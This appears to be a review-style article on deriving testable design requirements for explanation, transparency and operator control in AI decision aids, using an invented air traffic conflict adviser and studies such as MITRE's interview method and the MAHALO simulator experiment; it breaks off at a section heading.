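# Deriving design requirements for explanation, transparency and operator control in AI decision aids

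## What decision aids, operators and design requirements are

An AI decision aid is a computer system that recommends or ranks courses of action for a person who makes or approves the decision. That person, the operator, is trained for the job, uses the aid's advice and is responsible for the outcome. Air traffic controllers, ships' navigators and clinicians are all operators in this sense. A design requirement is a written, testable statement of what a product must do or achieve. Many of the hardest requirements for a decision aid concern the operator: what the aid must show and explain, and what the operator must be able to change or stop. Designers can guess at these requirements, or they can derive them from evidence about operators at work and then test whether the resulting aid leads to better decisions.

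Guessing at design requirements has often failed, because people can rely on automation too much or too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people do or do not rely on machines, gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Correcting one of these problems can easily make the other worse.

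### An adviser for air traffic controllers

An invented example illustrates the terms. An air traffic controller watches a block of airspace on a radar display and keeps aircraft apart by radioing instructions to pilots. A software adviser runs beside the radar display. It reads each aircraft's position, height, speed and planned route, and projects the paths ten minutes ahead. If the projected paths bring two aircraft within five nautical miles of each other at the same height, the adviser flags the pair and lists up to three turns that would keep them apart. A machine-learning model, trained on past traffic, ranks the turns. The controller can accept a turn, alter it, reject it or ignore the list, and only the controller speaks to the pilots. All the adviser's numbers, here and later, are illustrative and are not taken from air traffic rules.

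The adviser will sometimes be wrong. Its data may be missing a storm cell, or its calculation may leave out a third aircraft. Whether the controller catches the mistake depends partly on workload, the mental effort a task demands relative to what the operator can give. A controller can examine every proposed turn when there are four aircraft on the display, but perhaps not when there are twenty.

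### Situation awareness

To judge a proposed turn, the controller needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. Mica Endsley's 1988 definition is the standard one, and *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies committee report on people working with AI in military operations, sets it out in three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is there, such as two aircraft at the same height on converging headings. Level 2 is comprehending what it means, in this case that the two are in conflict and the northern one is easier to move. Level 3 is projecting what comes next, in this case that the aircraft will pass three miles apart in six minutes if left alone, and that a right turn would send the northern one towards a third aircraft. The levels build on each other, so a controller who has not noticed the third aircraft cannot foresee trouble with it.

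The same report cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, in a variety of fields, in which situation awareness predicted performance. This count of positive results does not give the size of the effect, but it is reason enough for a design to protect situation awareness.

The operator needs awareness of the aid as well as of the traffic, and uncertainty can arise at every level. According to the National Academies committee, the data may be missing or stale, the system may have misinterpreted them, and its projection may be wrong. Separately, the chosen action may not bring the desired result. A single confidence figure beside a proposed turn combines all of these uncertainties, so a controller who sees "80 per cent" cannot tell whether the doubt comes from an old radar track or an unpredictable pilot.

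### Transparency, explanation and operator control

Transparency is the information the display shows, without the operator having to ask, about the aid's state, intentions, basis, expected results and reliability. For the adviser, this could be a line tracing the proposed turn, the predicted gap after it, and a mark on every aircraft the adviser has checked the turn against. An explanation answers a question about one piece of advice, such as why the adviser proposed this turn, why it didn't propose a left turn, or what would happen if the southern aircraft climbed instead. Operator control is the operator's power to reject, change, constrain, take over or stop what the aid does. For example, a controller can constrain the adviser by barring it from proposing turns into a certain zone.

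Researchers distinguish transparency from explanation in different ways. Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, separates them by time. Display transparency should be "current and prospective", while explainable AI is "primarily retrospective" and helps operators build mental models, their working picture of how the system behaves. The National Academies committee makes the same division but treats both as parts of a wider "system transparency". Corporate guidelines make little distinction between the two. *Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems* (Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues, 2022) reviews the AI ethics guidelines of 16 organisations, most of them Finnish. Of the 14 that had guidelines on transparency, 13 treated explainability as part of it. These guidelines are mostly concerned with customers and general users, who seldom have only minutes to act, which may be why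 the organisations saw no need for a distinction based on time. The definitions remain unsettled, and Verhagen's doctoral dissertation at Delft (2026) includes defining the two terms among its research questions.

The definitions above distinguish transparency from explanation by whether the display or the operator starts the exchange. This usually gives the same result as Endsley's distinction, which is based on time. But the answer to a what-if question is an explanation even though it concerns the future, and a reason printed beside the advice is transparency even though it describes how the adviser reached its ranking. Sorting by who starts the exchange is more useful for writing requirements because it determines what must always be on the screen and what can appear only on request.

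Endsley's line still matters in practice, however. The National Academies committee thinks that operators in fast-moving work will decide mainly from the real-time display, and that explanations will mainly improve the mental model they bring to later decisions. When operators have time to read an explanation, it can inform the decision at hand. A controller with six minutes can ask the adviser for its reasons, but one with forty seconds needs the important information to be on the display already. This is expert judgement rather than an experimental result, and the committee reports a dissenting view that people under pressure may be too busy to evaluate even a good display, so their understanding has to come from training and briefing beforehand or review afterwards.

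Neither showing nor explaining gives the operator any power to intervene. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, reviewed twelve articles on safety-critical systems and concluded that oversight requires more than transparency. The overseer needs both "epistemic access", enough knowledge to understand what the system is doing, and "causal power", the ability to intervene. A controller who can see that the adviser has missed a storm, but cannot stop it from proposing turns into the storm, must reject the same bad advice again and again. If the controller has a stop button but cannot see the adviser's data, they do not know when to press it. Intervening also takes time. One article in the review reports that people in automated cars often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take over. That figure does not transfer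 to air traffic control, but any requirement for a stop or takeover function has to allow for some such delay.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of following the aid's advice, whatever the operator's attitude. Operators' beliefs about the aid shape their trust, which shapes their intention to rely on it, but workload, lack of time and confidence in their own skill can all affect whether they act on that intention. A controller who distrusts the adviser may still accept the turn it suggests in a busy minute because they have no better idea, and another who trusts it may turn the aircraft unaided because that is quicker than reading the list. Researchers therefore get only weak evidence of reliance from a questionnaire about trust, or of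 trust from a log of accepted turns.

A designer should aim for appropriate reliance, which means that the operator follows advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Much of the older literature uses the slightly broader terms "misuse" and "disuse". High trust is no substitute for appropriate reliance, and Lee and See advise designers, "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust."

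Their argument depends on how well trust matches capability, which they call calibration. They add that trust should also rise and fall as capability does, and should attach to particular functions rather than to the whole machine. Suppose the adviser's first-ranked turn is safe 98 times in 100 in clear weather and 70 times in 100 near storms. A controller who trusts it at one steady level between the two is too wary in clear weather and too ready to agree near storms. Anything that raises this controller's trust in both conditions, such as a smoother interface, corrects the wariness but makes the controller even more ready to agree near storms. A display that clearly shows the difference between the two conditions would help.

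Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to an aid's capability. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. According to the research that the National Academies committee reviewed, explanations can also increase trust and lead to over-reliance, even when they give the reader no meaningful new information. A designer who succeeds in making operators trust an aid could therefore make the operators' decisions worse.

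### What makes a sentence a requirement

"The adviser should be transparent and easy to use" states a goal rather than a requirement. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist from its systems engineering handbook, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for goals. The sentence also combines two thoughts in one statement, and "easy" is on NASA's list of unverifiable terms, along with "user-friendly", "adequate" and "quickly", so no test could show that the adviser had failed to meet it.

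Engineers at Rolls-Royce worked out a pattern that prevents much of this. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, published in 2009, build each requirement from an optional precondition, an optional trigger, the name of the system, the word "shall" and the system's response. "While" introduces a state, "when" introduces an event, and "if … then" handles things that nobody wants to happen, which in the engineers' experience early requirements often leave out. Glinz (2020), in *Specifying with Natural Language*, gives a similar template with a place at the end for a restriction such as a time limit. For the adviser the results might read:

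- When the adviser predicts that two aircraft will pass within five nautical miles of each other, the adviser shall display the predicted closest distance within two seconds.
- If the adviser has received no position report from an aircraft for 12 seconds, then the adviser shall mark that aircraft's data as old within one second.

Each requirement has a subject (the adviser), a required behaviour and a limit. It also has a condition, unless it holds at all times, as in the Rolls-Royce engineers' example that an engine control system shall prevent overspeed.

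A requirement must come with a way to verify it, and it needs rewriting if nobody can think of one. NASA advises engineers to identify the verification approach while developing the requirement. LSU's *Writing Requirements* (2022), a course module in space systems engineering, teaches students the value of giving each requirement a rationale and a preliminary verification technique. For the closest-distance requirement, engineers could replay 200 recorded conflicts and compare time stamps.

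When Mavin and colleagues rewrote part of an aero-engine certification document in their pattern, the new version was free of five of the eight faults they counted. But they had developed the pattern on that same text, and they measured the quality of the sentences, not of any engine. A perfectly formed requirement can still specify the wrong thing, so engineers separate verification, which checks that the product meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that they are the right requirements.

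### Feature requirements and performance requirements

Both of the adviser's requirements above are feature requirements, which are testable statements of what the aid must present or allow. A performance requirement is a testable statement of what the operator and aid must achieve together, such as "In the agreed test traffic, controllers using the adviser shall reject at least 80 per cent of its unsafe turns." A second requirement would set a minimum acceptance rate for safe turns, because a controller who rejected every turn would meet the first.

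NASA warns that sentences beginning "The operator shall…" almost always describe operations rather than requirements on a product. For example, "The controller shall check every turn for storms" instructs the controller but requires nothing of the adviser. Yet the guideline *Writing Good Requirements* offers as a model a clerk who "shall be able to complete" ten customer orders in less than two hours. This is consistent with NASA's warning because the sentence sets a measurable result that the system must make possible. A performance requirement for a decision aid should do the same.

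An acceptance criterion specifies the measure, threshold and test conditions used to judge whether a requirement is met. Recorded data and a clock may be enough to test a feature requirement. Testing a performance requirement usually requires a human-in-the-loop simulation, an experiment in which real people work in a simulated task environment. The test conditions then include who the controllers are, how heavy the traffic is, and how many of the adviser's turns are unsafe.

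An aid can meet every feature requirement and still fail its performance requirement. In a hypothetical test, 20 controllers each handle 50 simulated conflicts, and in five of the 50 the adviser's first-ranked turn is unsafe because its calculation left out a third aircraft. Every required feature works: the distances appear on time, the adviser marks each aircraft it has checked, and clicking "why" brings up the true explanation that, of the turns on offer, this one leaves the widest gap between the two aircraft in conflict. The controllers accept 880 of the 900 safe turns and 55 of the 100 unsafe ones. They therefore reject only 45 per cent of the unsafe turns, and the requirement was 80 per cent. Someone who looked only at overall acceptance, 935 turns in 1,000, would miss this failure.

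Engineers cannot build a decision aid from a performance requirement alone, because it sets a target without indicating what to put on the screen. Testing it also requires trained people and happens late in the project. Feature requirements are easy to check and can guide the work from the start. NASA suggests asking why the project needs each requirement, since the answer may point to the real requirement. For a decision aid's feature requirement, the answer should be a performance requirement, and if there isn't one, the feature may be unnecessary.

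### From evidence to revision

Deriving requirements means keeping these things connected. The work starts with evidence, which may come from interviews, simulator experiments or an operator model, a computer model that predicts how an operator will respond to an aid. It then follows the steps below, illustrated with the adviser's marks on checked aircraft.

| Step | What it contains | The adviser (illustrative) |
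|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What operators do, say or get wrong | In interviews, controllers report that they look for a third aircraft before they order a turn |
| Operator need | What the operator must know or be able to do | To know which aircraft the adviser has taken into account |
| Requirement | What the aid must do, or what operator and aid must achieve | The adviser shall mark each aircraft that it has checked; controllers shall reject unsafe turns |
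| Acceptance criterion | Measure, threshold and test conditions | Marks within two seconds in 200 replayed conflicts; 80 per cent of unsafe turns rejected in the agreed traffic |
| Test | The check itself | A replay for the marks, a human-in-the-loop simulation for the rejections |
| Revision | What the team changes after the result | The marks pass and the rejections fail, so the team goes back over the earlier steps |

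NASA asks that engineers be able to trace each requirement up to the need behind it and down to whatever depends on it. This helps them find the fault when a test fails. In the example, the adviser drew its marks correctly, as the requirement specified, but the controllers still missed the third aircraft. The interviews may also have been sound. The most likely weak point is the step from need to requirement, because one unmarked aircraft among twenty marked ones is hard to notice. The team might then write: "If the radar shows an aircraft near the proposed turn that the adviser has not checked, then the adviser shall highlight that aircraft within one second." They would have to use the simulator again to find out whether controllers do better with the highlight.

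## Finding out what operators need to know and do

Before an aid exists, designers have to work from how operators do the job now and from what operators say about a machine they have never used. The current job is the more reliable starting point.

### Breaking the job into decisions

Goal-directed task analysis is a method Endsley developed to find out what situation awareness a job requires. The analyst interviews experienced operators about their goals, then breaks each goal into subgoals and identifies the decisions each one involves. For each decision, the analyst asks what the operator needs to know and sorts the answers into the three levels of perceiving, understanding and projecting. Other operators then correct the result. The analysis covers the information operators need, regardless of how today's equipment provides it. For example, it would include the distance between two aircraft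 but not "look at the radar", which is only one way of getting information.

For the air traffic controller, one subgoal is to resolve a predicted conflict. An invented analysis of it might contain three decisions:

| Decision | Perceive | Understand | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these two aircraft need an instruction? | Positions, heights, speeds, planned routes | Whether either is about to turn or level off | Closest distance if nobody acts, and how soon |
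| Which aircraft should turn, and which way? | Nearby aircraft, storm cells, closed airspace | Which aircraft has room, and what the turn would cost it | Distance from every nearby aircraft after the turn |
| Is the turn working? | The pilot's reply, the new heading | Whether the aircraft is turning as instructed | Whether the gap will open in time |

Designers can compare this table with what they plan to build. The adviser flags conflicts and lists turns, which helps with the first two decisions. It doesn't help with the third, so a controller who has accepted a turn must still watch for a pilot who misheard it. This limit may be sensible, but the team should choose it deliberately.

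The analysis has gaps of its own. It does not rank the items, so it gives no help in deciding which ones to drop when the controller is busy. And because it describes the job without an aid, it leaves out what the controller must know about the adviser, such as which aircraft it has failed to check. (The SAFE-AI framework applies the same three levels to the AI itself.)

### Interviewing experts about a future aid

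MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, developed an interview method to fill that second gap. In the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on people working with automation, grouped the advice into ten themes, and wrote interview questions to go with them.

The interview lasts 90 minutes. In the first 30, the interviewer describes the planned aid in enough detail for the expert to imagine using it, and reassures the expert that it will not replace them. The expert then names their three to five main tasks, picks out the most mentally demanding, and describes how they use their current automation and where it is inadequate.

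This opening part ends with the critical decision probe, which asks for a real incident. The interviewer might say, "Tell me about a time when you didn't have the information you needed to make a decision." The probe only collects quick examples, though the full technique it is based on can take an hour for one incident. A controller might recall turning one aircraft and finding a minute later that it was closing on another, and the interviewer would ask what revealed the problem.

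The remaining hour goes to more specific questions. When does your system typically give unreliable information? What have you missed because it didn't stand out? What would worry you if a newcomer took over your job?

McDermott and colleagues want three to five experts in each role as a bare minimum, so that one or two people's experience does not skew the results. If both controllers and their supervisors will use the adviser, that means at least six interviews. Six interviews can reveal a need but are too few to show how common it is.

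Afterwards the team codes the notes by labelling each passage with the themes it relates to, preferably no more than two or three. Each passage has to keep its context, since "yes, it takes into account the terrain" is useless without the question that prompted it. In interviews for an Army planning tool, one person wanted to override the software's route analysis because a dry creek bed may be impassable after three days of rain. The team coded this comment as directability. The invented remarks below show how a controller's answers might fall under the ten themes.

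| Theme | What it covers | A controller might say |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | What the aid is doing, and on what basis | "Has it counted the aircraft that just called in?" |
| Predictability | What the aid and the situation will do next | "I need to see where that turn puts him in five minutes." |
| Directing attention | When to alert the operator, and to what | "Tell me if the pilot hasn't started turning." |
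| Exploring the solution space | Producing and comparing options | "Let me see the left turn beside the right turn." |
| Adaptability | Coping with the unexpected | "When a runway closes, every plan changes." |
| Directability | Redirecting, constraining or stopping the aid | "Keep it out of the north-east corner today." |
| Calibrated trust | When to rely on the aid and when to check | "Near storms I'd check every turn." |
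| Common ground | Shared goals and assumptions | "It has to know I'm saving that height for an arrival." |
| Information presentation | How to make information easy to take in | "Not another line of text beside the aircraft." |
| Design process | How designers should involve users | Nothing: the advice is for the design team |

A project does not need to cover every theme, and the Army team concentrated on six. McDermott and colleagues also think it is usually unnecessary to measure whether two coders agree, because requirements work seldom has time for it. Skipping this check can affect the design, since another coder might have classified the creek bed example as calibrated trust and led the designers towards a warning instead of an override. The coded passages become the basis for written requirements.

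### Working out who depends on whom

Interview notes seldom settle how operator and aid should share a task. Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, approach this through interdependence analysis. The team lists the subtasks and the capacities each one needs. It then considers each party in turn as the performer, with the other in support. The performer may be able to do the subtask fully, do it with less than perfect reliability, contribute but need help, or not do it at all. The supporter's help may be impossible, useful for speed, useful for reliability, or essential. From these ratings the team works out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct. Here is an invented row for the adviser:

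| Subtask and capacity | Adviser performs, controller supports | Controller performs, adviser supports | What each must observe, predict or direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a proposed turn against storms. Needs current weather and a sense of what pilots will accept | The adviser can do it, but not reliably, because its weather data may be old. The controller can improve reliability, because pilots report storms by radio | The controller can do it, but less reliably when busy. The adviser can speed it up by drawing the turn over the weather | The controller must observe the age of the weather data, predict where the turn leads, and be able to close an area to further proposals. The adviser must receive the closed areas |

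The controller has a part in the storm check, which is the reason for displaying the age of the weather data. A simple division of labour would assign the check to the adviser alone and miss this. Observability, predictability and directability are also MITRE themes, so coded interview notes can help fill in the last column.

The ratings are the team's own judgements. Until the adviser is built, the ratings in its half of the row are forecasts, and the team should revise them once somebody has measured how often the adviser misses a storm.

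### Borrowed questions and lists

Teams can also use an existing question bank, which is a collection of the questions that users ask of an AI, sorted by kind. *Questioning the AI* (Liao et al., 2020) presents one built with designers of AI products. It covers a system's data, accuracy and general logic, as well as why the system gave one output, why it didn't give another, and what would happen if the input changed. The bank can help teams notice a kind of question that nobody raised in the interviews. But it records users' questions second-hand, through designers, and gives little indication of which ones a controller has time for.

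A literature review can supply a similar starting list. To prepare for an AI that would work alongside air traffic controllers, Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center drew on 48 publications in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023). They found that developers need information about a model's internal operations, while end users mainly need to know why it produced a result. Domain experts such as controllers want that explained in terms of their profession rather than the technology, and they understand explanations best when these contrast one result with another. In safety-critical work, the information should arrive at quieter moments.

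The review's more specific list shows why a team can't just copy such findings. For air traffic control systems, it includes routes, clearances and other aircraft's positions, which controllers need, but also the position of one's "own vehicle" and the diagnosis of its subsystems, which are a pilot's concerns. The review also looks for information that increases acceptance, which is a different aim from appropriate reliance. For example, it reports that people accept a system more readily when they learn that colleagues trust it. Showing controllers that their colleagues approve of the adviser would raise their trust in it whether or not the turns it recommended were safe.

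In co-design workshops, future users help design the interface. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four such workshops with a total of twelve computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience. Each participant first had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started regrading every answer themselves, then found this inefficient and frustrating. The groups then discussed what they needed and built paper mock-ups.

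Four needs emerged: a clear understanding of their own role, insight into the AI's abilities and decisions, a meaningful contribution, and contact with colleagues and with the AI. Two groups left out an accept-or-reject button for each answer because it would have drawn them back into grading. Probably no one would have proposed this in an interview beforehand. The adviser could cause the same problem if it made controllers respond to every proposed turn. Some participants wanted a human-like AI colleague, but this idea needs more caution because Faas and colleagues note that it may increase bias. Grading can be put off, so workshops about it can't show which of these features would remain useful in a busy control room.

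### Why people's answers mislead

Most of these methods rely at some point on asking people what they want, and the wording of the question affects the answer. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who are offered a particular explanation tend to accept it because they see no downside, which researchers call the why-not mentality. The downside appears later, when the explanation takes up attention that the operator needs for something else.

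An open question, such as "What would you want explained?", avoids presenting people with an offer but makes them imagine a need. That introduces hypothetical bias, a gap between what people say about an imagined situation and what they do in a real one. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste et al., 2026) traces the idea to experimental economics, where people often name a higher price for something if they will not have to pay it.

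People may also turn down information they need. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) draws on a psychological framework in which people weigh how useful information will be, how it will make them feel, and how it fits what they already know. People may therefore avoid explanations of risks and failures, or dismiss an explanation as redundant because they overestimate their own understanding. A controller might reject a panel on the adviser's weaknesses for either reason. But the framework describes people in general, and training may make operators less likely to reject such information.

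One remedy is to ask about needs that arose in earlier use. Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, did this with open questions, so that people could think of a real situation. Deters and colleagues went further and asked 66 people what they had been doing when they needed an explanation. The answers yielded 17 kinds of behaviour, such as going back and forth between screens, and eight kinds of system event. A team could look for similar signs when controllers use a prototype of the adviser. A controller who keeps reopening the same turn, or measures a distance that is already on the screen, may need an explanation without having asked for one. These signs come from people's memories of everyday software, so the team would have to check that they also indicate a need for explanation at a radar display.

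Another remedy is to record which explanations people choose to open. Deters and colleagues did this in an earlier study by providing explanations at every point in a program. Participants could experience the burden of an unnecessary explanation, but someone had to write all the explanations first, which is impractical for a large system.

These biases are a reason to depart from MITRE's advice on short interviews. When an expert has only an hour, McDermott and colleagues suggest cutting or shortening the critical decision probe and the questions about current automation. But those parts cover things that have happened, so the team would do better to keep them and cut "What do you want the automation to tell you as it's working for you?" The guide marks that question as especially productive, and it may well produce many answers, but the expert would be describing a machine they have to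 imagine.

### Interviews, surveys and focus groups compared

*How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2025) compared interviews, focus groups and surveys as ways to find out what employees at a large German IT consulting company needed explained about their software. The software was a personnel management system they already used, not an AI aid. Some participants first named their needs freely, then saw a taxonomy of explanation needs and could add more. Under that procedure, nine interviewees named 133 distinct needs (14.8 each), a focus group of six named 27 (4.5 each), and 188 survey respondents named 364 (1.9 each). Of the 895 people who started the survey, only 277 finished it.

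Interviews were also the most efficient, yielding about 11.5 distinct needs per person-hour, counting the interviewer's time, compared with 9.3 for the survey and 4.5 for the focus group. The advantage over the survey is small, and only 25 needs turned up in both. Obaidi and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, but a large survey isn't possible for an aid with a few dozen potential users.

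The timing of the checklist also mattered. The nine interviewees named 96 distinct needs before they saw it, and it prompted another 37. Nine other interviewees, who had the checklist from the start, named only 105. Obaidi and colleagues conclude that an early checklist may narrow people's thinking. But the why-not mentality could account for some of the extra 37, since the checklist offers people explanations they can simply accept. The study counted needs without testing whether anyone would use the explanations, so a method that encouraged people to say yes would produce a high count.

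### Needs that appeared only in use

What experts say they need can be far from what they turn out to need in practice, as a Norwegian hospital project shows. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) followed the project for 18 months. The AI estimated an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Its developers first asked clinicians what explanations they would need to trust it, but the clinicians couldn't say, even when shown mock-ups.

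The developers then showed three clinicians the prediction without an explanation and waited for questions. The predicted risk for the first infant was 1 per cent, which matched the clinicians' view, and nobody asked anything. The prediction for the second infant was also 1 per cent, but this time the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them, a specialist in cerebral palsy, asked, "Is it possible for me to see what the model has seen?"

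The developers observed that when the clinicians disagreed about an infant, one of them replayed a ten-second piece of video and pointed until the others saw what she saw. They therefore built a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch of video, so that clinicians could replay the high-scoring stretches and judge for themselves. The developers had expected to need technical explanations of how the model worked, but the clinicians did not ask for them.

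The AI put the eighth infant's risk at 76 per cent, but the clinicians thought it was low. The specialist's first thought was, "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and carried out a further assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the infant more closely.

Sporsem and colleagues found that the system must present evidence in a form that lets users test its output against their own assessment. They call this an evaluative requirement. For the adviser, this might mean letting the controller play a proposed turn forward and watch the gaps change, instead of reading why the model ranked it first. They also warn of an illusion of understanding, in which clinicians who can match a high score to a clenched fist may assume that the model reasons as they do and then give it too much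 weight.

The study covers three clinicians and nine infants. Two of its authors were also informants, and one of them may benefit financially if the system is sold. The developers judged the graph by whether clinicians trusted the predictions, so it is unclear whether they trusted the right ones. To protect the infants, the team could show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment, so the study couldn't test whether the graph improves that decision. In a simulator, a team can show the advice before the decision and deliberately make some of it wrong.

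## What experiments in simulators show designers

In a human-in-the-loop simulation, the team controls both the traffic and the advice, so it knows which advice was wrong and can count how many operators followed it. Interviews can't provide this count. But the team can base a design requirement on the count only if it can tell which feature of the aid was responsible for the result.

### Building an experiment around one feature

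Suppose designers want to know whether the adviser should highlight aircraft it has not checked. In an invented experiment, 16 controllers each handle 40 conflicts, 20 with the highlight and 20 without. In four of each 20, the top-ranked turn is unsafe because the adviser has not checked a third aircraft. The controllers reject 52 of the 64 unsafe turns with the highlight and 30 of the 64 without it, and they accept safe turns equally often in both versions. This result is a good reason to require the highlight. If the highlighted version had also listed fewer turns, the designers could not tell which change had helped.

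Each controller uses both versions because controllers differ so much that a comparison between two small groups might only reflect who was in them. Half start with the highlight and half without it, so that practice and tiredness affect both versions equally. Giving each version to a separate group takes more people. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), researchers split 92 people into four groups of 23 in a simulated chemical plant control room and gave an AI aid to the group with the most support. The participants had trained in chemical engineering and were 25 years old on average, but only some knew how a control room operates. They are easier to recruit than experienced operators, but may treat advice differently.

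Realistic simulations are also expensive to staff. In the simulations for *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (2023), three people played the pilots and talked with the controllers. In simpler simulators, the controller clicks on an instruction and the aircraft follows it automatically. These simulators can test whether controllers notice a missing aircraft, but not whether they would notice that a pilot had misheard an instruction to turn.

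Some of the advice in a simulator experiment has to be wrong, because if all of it is good, designers can't tell appropriate reliance from blind agreement. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, told controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. Five experienced controllers then accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice. Two people said afterwards that they had accepted advice they disagreed with, and one said there was "no reason to distrust" it. Nine trainees in a companion experiment accepted only 26 of 36. The two experiments differed in other ways, so experience may not explain the gap. Neither figure shows how controllers would treat advice they knew could be wrong.

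The time limit in a simulator experiment should match the time operators have on the job. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, define a power grid operator's "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Similarly, if two aircraft will be too close in six minutes and a turn needs two minutes to open the gap, the air traffic controller has four minutes to decide. A simulator that pauses while the controller reads an explanation makes the explanation look more useful than it would be at work.

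During each run, the simulator can record what the controller accepts, changes or rejects, and how long each response takes. Questions about workload and understanding usually wait for a pause or the end, since answering them is itself a task. Controllers can also think aloud, as they did in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) while watching AI agents run a simulated sector. They saw that one agent was too cautious about a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, because the speeds differed by only 12 knots. A log of accepted and rejected advice would not have shown why they disagreed. But talking takes attention, so a team should not rely on response times from the same runs.

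### MAHALO: matching the controller's own solutions

Conformance is how closely an aid's advice matches the operator's own way of solving a problem. Researchers first studied it in air traffic control in the MUFASA project. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports the project's test of 16 professional controllers. Some of the advice they received was a disguised replay of their own earlier solutions. The controllers accepted this advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster. Yet they rejected 61 of 256 replays (23.8 per cent), according to TU Delft's project summary, *MUFASA 2*.

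In the 2015 experiments, which followed up on this puzzle, trainees accepted 14 of 18 solutions that matched their own and 12 of 18 that didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Controllers may also reject their own solutions because they don't always solve a conflict in the same way. Westin, Borst and Hilburn found 10 of the 14 participants consistent across four attempts, but only when they counted anyone who met at least one of four definitions of consistency. An aid can match a controller on one definition and not on another. For example, turning aircraft A behind B and turning B in front of A are different instructions that produce the same arrangement.

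MAHALO, a European research project that ended in 2022, tested conformance together with transparency. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) describes the project's main experiment, with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden. Two were excluded because of errors in their data, leaving 18 Italian participants with an average of about 21 years' experience and 14 Swedish participants with about 17.

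Each controller first solved six scenarios by hand, six times each, for a total of 36 conflicts. The team rotated the airspace so that the controllers wouldn't recognise the repeats. It then prepared three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the individual controller's preferences, and group advice followed those of the whole group. Optimised advice came from an algorithm that ignored preferences and tried to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

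Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised a software agent that handled routine traffic and proposed turns for two of the conflicts. There were three displays:

- a line showing the proposed heading
- the line and a diagram of the speeds and headings that would bring the aircraft too close to another
- the line, the diagram and a text explanation that included the target separation, meaning how far apart the advice aimed to keep the two aircraft.

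Each controller completed 18 runs, receiving each kind of advice with each display in both conflicts. All the controllers could accept or alter a suggested turn, but only the Swedish controllers could reject it. After each response, the simulator paused while they rated how much they agreed with the advice, how well they understood it and how closely it resembled their own solution. They rated their workload at the end of each run.

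Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure. Conformance did have effects, but their direction depended on the country and the conflict:

| Country and conflict | Target separation of the optimised advice | Controllers' agreement with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 nautical miles | Higher for optimised than for personal or group |
| Italy, B | 7.7 nautical miles | No overall difference between the three kinds |
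| Sweden, A | 10.7 nautical miles | Higher for personal and optimised than for group |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 nautical miles | Higher for personal and group than for optimised |

The controllers' changes to the advice followed a similar pattern. In Italy's conflict A, they changed the separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles when the advice was optimised and 1.62 when it was personal. In Sweden's conflict A, the averages were 2.02 for optimised advice and 0.70 for personal advice, but the differences between pairs were not significant. Response time and workload each varied with conformance in only one of the four cases.

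One reason for the inconsistency is that "optimised" meant different things in the two countries. The Italian version gave its advice about 20 seconds into the scenario and aimed for a fairly tight gap, while the Swedish version gave it at 96 to 114 seconds and aimed for a wider one. Another problem is that the team had too little data to train a model for each controller, so it based the personal advice on patterns in each controller's earlier solutions, and most controllers had varied their approach. In Italy's conflict A, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the personal advice was, so the comparison there can hardly show the effect of conformance.

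Westin and colleagues then divided the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the separation the optimised advice aimed for. The closer half tended to respond more favourably, and showing more information tended to widen the difference, plausibly because a controller who prefers seven miles can see that the advice aims for ten and correct it. But the analysis was exploratory, with only seven or nine people in each half. Of the 84 possible comparisons (seven measures, three displays and four combinations of country and conflict), 11 were significant, including one in the opposite direction. Chance alone would produce about four significant results.

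The researchers concluded that transparency should help operators judge whether advice suits the situation, even if they then accept less of it. This is a sensible aim, but the experiment couldn't test it because none of the advice was deliberately unsafe. MAHALO's *High-level questions*, which sets out the project's aims, includes the effects of traffic complexity and degraded operation, but the main experiment varied neither.

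### Which MAHALO guidelines the data support

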